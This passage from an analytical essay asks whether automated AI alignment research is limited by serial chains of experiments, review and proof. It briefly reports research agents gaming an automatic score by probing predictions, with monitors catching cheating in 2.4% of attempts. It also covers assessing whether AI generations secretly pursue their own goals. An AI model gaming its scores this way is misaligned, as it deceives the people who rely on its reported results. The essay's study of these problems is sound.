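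A single training run in the April experiment could take up to two hours. Splitting the 800 agent-hours among 1,000 agents gives each one 48 minutes, which may not be enough to finish one experiment. In six hours, each agent could do three two-hour runs in a row, and the team could do 3,000. That would be enough if the solution is one of 3,000 ideas that someone could list at the start. If finding it takes 20 rounds of two-hour runs, each based on the previous round's results, the work takes at least 40 hours however many agents there are.

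The agents would also need enough different ideas. Wen and colleagues sorted everything their agents proposed into 11 families of methods. A thousand agents spread across 11 families would repeat a lot of each other's work. They would also need enough chips to run a thousand experiments at once.

It is hard to tell from either study how much the rounds mattered. Scores rose over time in both, which could mean that later methods built on earlier ones, but the best score so far can never fall, so it also rises when agents keep trying unrelated ideas. A direct test would compare five agents that do 32 rounds each with 160 agents that do one round each. Both teams would try 160 methods, so any difference would come from the order of the work. Neither study includes this comparison. The closest is the test without a forum, which had only one run in each condition.

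For problems like these, with small models, a clear score and experiments of two hours or less, it is reasonable to say that automated researchers can turn months of research into days. Turning months into hours would require a problem that needs only a few rounds of experiments.

### When people have to check the work

Both experiments had an automatic score, so the agents could learn which methods worked without asking anyone, but they also tried to cheat. In April, some changed one prediction at a time and watched the score to find the right answers. The researchers had not predicted any of the tricks they caught. In August, monitors found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. Anthropic concluded that people still have to inspect both the results and the methods.

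Human review can slow research in two ways. When people have to read many separate results, the limit is labor, and more reviewers would help. When each step has to wait for someone to approve the last, review adds to the serial depth of the work. The August study largely avoided the labor problem because people could use the scores to find the few methods worth reading. Reading all 1,601 proposals at an hour each would have taken one person about ten months.

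Suppose the 12-month step from earlier also needs a month of human review at the end. It then takes 13 months without AI and 4.3 months with thinking 30 times as fast, so the speedup falls from 3.6 times to 3.0. Review takes up a larger share of the time as experiments get shorter. If experiments took a week instead of three months, the accelerated step would take about a month and a half, and review would be two thirds of it.

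Carlsmith points out that agents could keep working while people review what they have already produced, with people intervening only if they find a problem. If reviewers reject one step in ten, the agents lose the month of work built on each rejected step, an average of 0.1 months per step, instead of waiting a full month for review at every step. This works as long as reviewers find a problem before it does serious harm, so it suits experiments on small models much better than a decision to deploy a new AI.

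*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a plan built on a series of such decisions. Each generation of AI helps to assess the safety of the next by estimating how likely it is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. If the assessment is good enough, the developers deploy the new generation, which then helps to assess its successor. No generation can start work until the assessment that clears it is finished, so if people need two months for each assessment, five generations take at least ten months, however fast the AI is.

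Developers could shorten this by leaving more of the assessment to AI, and under the plan they would do so over time. But the assessment requires the kind of judgment that people find hardest to check. Training AI on human approval may also remove only the mistakes that reviewers notice. When agents write far more papers than people can read carefully, reviewers feel pressure to hurry and so miss more mistakes.

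More papers may not make the conclusion much safer either. Suppose each of ten studies has a 30% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous AI. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and the theory has a 10% chance of being false. If a false theory would lead all ten to clear the AI, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%, and another thousand studies based on the same theory would not bring it below that.

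One of the paper's proposals would reduce how much people have to read. From time to time, an agent would design a few new studies that capture what a large body of work has found, and people would check those studies closely. A separate agent would test the new studies by trying to predict the original papers' conclusions from them. This could shorten the review, but somebody would still have to judge what the results imply about the next AI.

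Carlsmith is more optimistic about research that experiments can check. He compares it with biology or physics, where people have a good record of telling sound work from bad. He would automate this empirical research first, then use a lot of it to find better ways of checking conceptual work, where people can only think and argue. This order is sensible, but the conceptual work has to wait until the empirical stage succeeds. For that reason among others, Carlsmith thinks developers would still need to hold back AI capabilities even after they had automated alignment research.

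### Adding AI labor or multiplying human understanding

How much research people should do before automated researchers take over depends partly on how human and AI work combine. In *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, Gietelink Oldenziel contrasts two simple models. In the additive model, alignment needs a certain amount of research, and people and AI each contribute some of it. In the multiplicative model, people increasingly manage AI researchers, and human understanding multiplies the AI's work because the results depend on how well people can direct and judge it.

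Suppose people have contributed 1,000 units of work and AI will contribute 100,000. If people do 10% more work now, the total rises by only 0.1% in the additive model, but the final output rises by 10% in the multiplicative model. A pause before AI can do research would therefore be almost worthless under the additive model and quite valuable under the multiplicative one.

One reader doubted that human supervision would limit progress for long. They expected developers to be held back more by being unable to deploy their more capable models safely. The reader would therefore work on tools for monitoring and checking AI, which help with every research problem. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that nobody can measure the risk of a given deployment scientifically, and that learning to do so would take fundamental research. Another reader found AI useful only for questions they could almost answer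 already, since they could then spot the wrong answers. They suggested that the multiplier can even be negative when someone who can't judge the answers acts on a convincing mistake.

The 2026 experiments support the additive model for one part of the work and the multiplicative model for another. Once the agents had a score to improve, human ideas added little, as the additive model predicts. But people chose the problems, built the tests and noticed the cheating. That part looks multiplicative, because a flaw in a test would have misdirected every agent that used it. The experiments can't show how much better the agents would have done with better tests, because both held the tests fixed.

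A further reply to Gietelink Oldenziel lists three kinds of problem that people should work on before AI takes over the research: those they must solve before they can use AI research safely, those AI will do little to speed up, and those that a few years of effort could turn into problems AI can speed up. Work on the last kind can save the most calendar time. Suppose a theoretical question would take ten years of human thought, and AI can't help because nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one. If people spend three years finding a reliable test for answers, AI that thinks 30 times as fast could then do the ten years of thinking in four months. The question would take three years and four months in total, nearly all of it human work.

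## Can serial depth be measured, and has AI shortened it?

Nobody has measured the serial depth of alignment. The chain lengths in the calculations so far, from the three steps of the example project to Soares's 25-year pieces, are assumptions. Researchers mostly learn how results depend on one another by finding the results, and until then they may miss a shorter route.

A whole field can miss the same shortcut. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes a solution produced by ChatGPT. According to the mathematician Terence Tao, everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard sequence of moves. The AI used a formula that was well known in related areas but that nobody had thought to apply to this type of question. If asked beforehand how many steps remained, experts would probably have counted the steps on the standard route.

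A false result can also lead people to overlook a route. People had struggled to find a particular mathematical object, arguably because an influential 1996 paper asserted that it couldn't exist. AI has since found one, and Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians now think the paper is wrong. A dependency graph drawn in 1997 would have left this route out.

The graph also changes with the available tools, so any measurement of depth applies to a particular set of methods and may be out of date a year later.

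### Trammell's two measurements

Trammell has proposed ways to measure how well research can be split into parallel work, using problems where a single number measures progress. His example is NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train to a fixed standard as quickly as possible.

One experiment would give increasingly large teams of AI agents the same problem and the same amount of time. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat one another's work or make the team harder to coordinate. Researchers could test whether better coordination software raises that size. Trammell warns that the experiment has to separate two causes of diminishing returns. Extra agents may add little because they are all working at once, or because the easy improvements are gone and the rest are harder for anyone.

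Comparing teams that do the same amount of work would help to tell these apart. Suppose the agents got these results:

| Team | Labor | Training time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 agents for 1 day | 10 agent-days | 10% |
| 100 agents for 1 day | 100 agent-days | 14% |
| 10 agents for 10 days | 100 agent-days | 30% |

The small team in the last row did as much work as the large one and saved more than twice as much time, so the large team lost something by doing its work all at once. The first two rows alone couldn't show this, because 14% might have been nearly all the improvement possible. Part of the loss could come from duplicated work rather than a lack of time to build on earlier results. If 1,000 agents with good coordination software still saved only 14% in a day, a long chain of steps would become the more likely explanation.

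For the other measurement, Trammell suggests in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* studying the improvements already made to the NanoGPT record. If two improvements each work without the other, different people could have found them at the same time. If one helps only when the other is in place, people probably had to find them in sequence.

For example, suppose improvements X and Y each cut training time by 10% alone, and by 19% together. Two independent 10% cuts would also save 19%, since 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81. But if Y does nothing alone and the pair still saves 19%, Y depends on X. Testing 20 improvements singly and in pairs takes 210 configurations, which is practical when each training run lasts minutes.

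This method can undercount or overcount serial steps. It can miss a step when two improvements work separately even though the first inspired the second. It can count an extra step when two improvements only work together, because one person may have tried both at once. The method also measures the route people took, which may be longer than necessary. Nobody seems to have published results from either measurement yet.

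### One agent or several, on the same budget

The closest published experiment fixed computing power rather than time. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with teams on six sets of tasks, including web browsing, financial analysis and software engineering. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The single agents and the teams had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

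Teams with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which is easy to divide. Teams whose agents communicated directly did 9.2% better than a single agent on web browsing. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on planning tasks from a game, where each move limits the next. If a single agent completed half of these planning tasks, the best kind of team would complete about 30% and the worst 15%.

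In the scheduling model, extra workers on a chain sit idle. In Kim and colleagues' teams, extra agents made performance worse, for two reasons. The budget was fixed, so each agent had less computing power for its own reasoning, and team members knew only what the others put in their messages, whereas a single agent keeps the whole history of a task in view. By Kim and colleagues' measure, teams also amplified errors, by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently and 4.4 when a coordinator checked the work.

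These results support the basic claim that a task's structure determines whether extra workers help. They don't measure how long any chain is, and they can't show how much time a team would save if every member had a full budget. Ten agents with ten times the computing power could at least make ten separate attempts at the planning task. Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it picks the best team structure for 87% of the cases held back for testing.

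Teams also helped less when a single agent was already good at the task, and adding agents tended to lower performance once the single agent's success rate was above about 45%. So as models improve, one long-running agent may become the better choice for routine research, and teams may keep their advantage mainly on problems no single agent can reliably solve.

### Better use of each experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) came closer to measuring chain time. It was designed to measure how well AI models choose experiments and learn from the results, separately from how well they write code. For each of eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model or a human expert decided what to try, and a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran it on a single chip. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing within 120 hours of calendar time, with one experiment running at a time. Jaffe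 and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37, so it needed about 17 hours on the chip to reach a result that took the expert 40. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a second chip would not have added rounds of learning from results, so it would not have given the expert the same advantage.

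This is good evidence that AI can shorten the time a sequence of experiments takes, but we can't tell from the ratio how many experiments were in the sequence. Suppose the expert ran 20 two-hour experiments in 40 hours. In its 17 hours, the model could have run fewer experiments, such as eight two-hour ones, or more, such as 34 half-hour ones.

Two other observations suggest that efficiency and the number of runs are only loosely related. Claude Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into one experiment, while people typically changed one thing at a time. When Claude Opus 4.8 did its own coding, it ran about three times as many training runs as when it worked through the separate coding agent, but its efficiency was almost the same (0.80 times the expert standard, compared with 0.84 with the agent).

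The measure counts only the hours when the chip is busy. Thinking and coding can add another 80 hours to an attempt, so the saving in calendar time could be larger or smaller than 2.3 times.

Recent models have improved more in how quickly they reach a good result than in how good their final results are. The efficiency of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

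They also did it without new concepts. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. A search through about 1,600 more experiments from the most efficient attempts found no new components either. The human experts' submissions had none, so this isn't a weakness specific to AI. A 40-hour task with a clear score rewards tuning and combining what already exists, and Soares's argument concerns research where that isn't enough.

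Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether models could predict an experiment's score from its description and the earlier results. As a baseline, they used the naive guess that the last score will repeat. The models have closed half the gap between that baseline and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it by about October 2030. A researcher could then skip many experiments of this kind, which would shorten the chain as well as speed it up.

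### The proofs of late 2026

Soares expected theory in particular to be hard to speed up, but in the second half of 2026 AI produced proofs of several famous conjectures. The best known is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20 that he and Claude had proved it.

The table compares this with three other results from the same year. The dates for the Riemann hypothesis come from a timeline by Alpöge, as summarized in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Scientific American describes the work on the Euler equations, which govern frictionless fluids, and Anthropic describes the work on Fermat's Last Theorem. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes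 an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength.

| Result | Time | Who worked on it | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up | About a year, mostly slow | Two mathematicians using AI models | An approach by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa |
| Attack on HAWK | 60 hours | One researcher and one AI model | A design that had survived two years of expert review |
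| Computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | A team of Claude agents | A complete human proof |
| Riemann hypothesis | 41 days, from October 6 to November 16 | One mathematician and Claude | A related AI proof and decades of number theory |

These times are upper limits on how long each final chain took, but they don't give the number of steps. Sixty hours could contain 60 one-hour steps or 3,600 one-minute steps. The times also depend on where the count begins. For the Riemann hypothesis, 41 days is the time since OpenAI published a related proof. Before then, Claude had attempted the problem and Anthropic had reported a partial result from that attempt. Counting from 1859 would give 167 years.

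Most of the chain behind the Riemann proof is human work. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Alpöge calls it a descendant of an argument that Stepanov used on a simpler version of the problem. The 41 days are not evidence that AI could have finished as fast without these earlier results.

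Even so, the part that remained was shorter than mathematicians had believed. OpenAI's October result was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one needed none. The number theorist Alexander Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", and it relied partly on techniques that he and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered. Mathematicians had expected to have to build a new theory before they could prove the result, but they could have skipped that stage.

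In March, Tao said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). A new type of mathematics may take a long sequence of steps, while a connection between existing areas may take only one, but somebody has to know both areas well enough to see it. AI models are trained on a far wider range of text than any mathematician has read, so they may be especially good at finding such connections.

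AI also took the steps faster. Alpöge wrote that he guided the work to the right setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) couldn't tell how much of Alpöge's success came from his skill with AI and how much from better models and more computing power, but guessed "surely some of both". If the skill matters a lot, the number of people who can direct AI well will limit how many such problems get solved at once, but not how quickly each can be solved.

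Work on the Euler equations is a more ordinary case. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge had AI help all year but made slow progress until mid-August. Their result was a key step toward the harder Navier–Stokes problem, which covers fluids with friction. According to Williams, OpenAI solved that problem in September, and Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution in November. The Euler step took about a year and the Navier–Stokes step took one to three months, with better models arriving in between.

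HAWK's reviewers had two years of calendar time, compared with the AI's 60 hours. Either they put little labor into this line of attack or nobody thought of it. In both cases, something other than the need for a long chain of sequential steps had protected the design.

### How far can we generalize from solved problems?

AI companies try many problems and announce the ones they solve, which are likely to be those that needed only a few more serial steps. OpenAI published 377 results on October 6, most of them from a single prompt, according to Torres. Such a list leaves out problems that remained unsolved after hundreds of attempts, which may need many more serial steps.

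Yudkowsky argues that this objection no longer works. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he accepts that one could reasonably ask whether AI was picking off the easier famous problems, but replies that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other result, as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. That removes the selection effect for the Riemann hypothesis, but it is only one problem, and its long history had left a great deal of theory for AI to draw on.

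The forecasts were far off. In July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they expected one around 2035. Tao had speculated about 2050. These errors don't show whether people overestimated the number of steps or underestimated how fast AI would complete them. But if specialists can be wrong by decades about a precisely stated problem that they have studied for 167 years, a confident claim that alignment's chain of steps is long, or that it is short, deserves little weight.

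The length of a proof doesn't measure its serial depth either. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) describes a five-page result that Anthropic posted on December 2, which settles a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces with a counterexample. The Riemann proof was about 17 million lines of code. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a version about 220 times shorter. The original's length depended more on how the AI wrote it than on how many results had to be proved in order.

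### The order of a proof and the order of discovery

A finished proof shows which results depend on which. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the argument as 14 components in four layers. Facts from arithmetic support one hard estimate, analysis turns that estimate into a statement about where a certain function can be zero, and that statement implies the hypothesis.

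However, mathematicians don't have to work through the layers in order. They can assume the estimate and prove what follows from it before anyone has proved the estimate. A proof checker has accepted the last two layers on that basis. Rubinstein's guide for human readers reduces the main inequality to 13 separate hypotheses, which 13 people could write out at the same time. In the example project, this means B can start once somebody knows what A's result will be, even if A isn't finished.

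In the work on Fermat's Last Theorem, Claude agents working in parallel wrote out the statements they needed, checked one another's statements and proved them, all in 11 days. They could divide the job because people had already found the proof, which had taken Andrew Wiles about seven years. The result shows how fast a large team can work from a known proof, but it is little evidence of how fast the team could have found one.

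A team can also divide an unsolved problem if someone can propose plausible intermediate statements. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that worked on a set of number theory predictions from the 1980s, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. If AI becomes good at guessing intermediate statements, more of a chain like this can be done in parallel. A wrong guess wastes the work that rests on it, so the gain depends on how often the guesses are right.

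This makes the claim that alignment is deeply serial more precise. The steps that must come in order are those where nobody can say what the next result should be until they have the previous one, as in Einstein's development of general relativity.

### What alignment lacks

Alpöge released his proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. By the next day, Rubinstein had used an AI agent and his university's servers to confirm that all 175,187 files were valid, and a second, independently written checker gave the same result. Neither check required anyone to understand the proof. Alignment researchers would have no such test for the claim that an AI reliably does what people intend.

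A test like this removes the wait for human review. It also lets an AI build on a long argument that no person has followed, because the test would expose any error in the middle.

Even in mathematics, the computer can't check everything. Torres lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted about such proofs. Three are whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. The other is whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by it. This was easy to check for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement is short and was already in Lean's public library. For alignment, this question is a large part of the problem, because people would still have to decide whether an AI with the proved property is safe.

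*TasteVal* gives a rough idea of how much a clear test helps. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the models, which had to build their own tests. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54, and that of the older Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see the score.

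The loss was only about half, but these tasks were mild because a correct score still existed and the models could guess roughly what it measured. Opus 5.0 often built its tests from public data that resembled the hidden data. An alignment researcher trying to predict how a much more capable AI will behave has no comparable data.

AI can help check arguments that are not written in code. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, became public. It was written without AI, but within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it. Similar review could shorten the time needed to check a long conceptual argument about alignment. But a developer deciding whether to deploy an AI needs to know that the argument has no errors, and establishing that is harder than finding an error.

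Human understanding may also remain a step that takes years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas in the Riemann proof to take years, according to Torres. Mathematicians can use the theorem in the meantime because they know exactly what it states. If alignment researchers needed to understand why a method works before they could trust it on a stronger AI, they could not postpone that understanding.

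Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI good at "anything you can definitely test", which could include some alignment theory. Agent foundations, which Soares considers more serial than most of the field, consists partly of mathematical conjectures. Once someone states one precisely, AI might settle it in weeks, as it did with older and more famous conjectures. If the serial part of agent foundations is proving theorems, Soares's estimate of how long it takes is probably out of date. If it is instead finding definitions that fit real AI systems, the 2026 proofs are much weaker evidence against him, because people had supplied the question each time.
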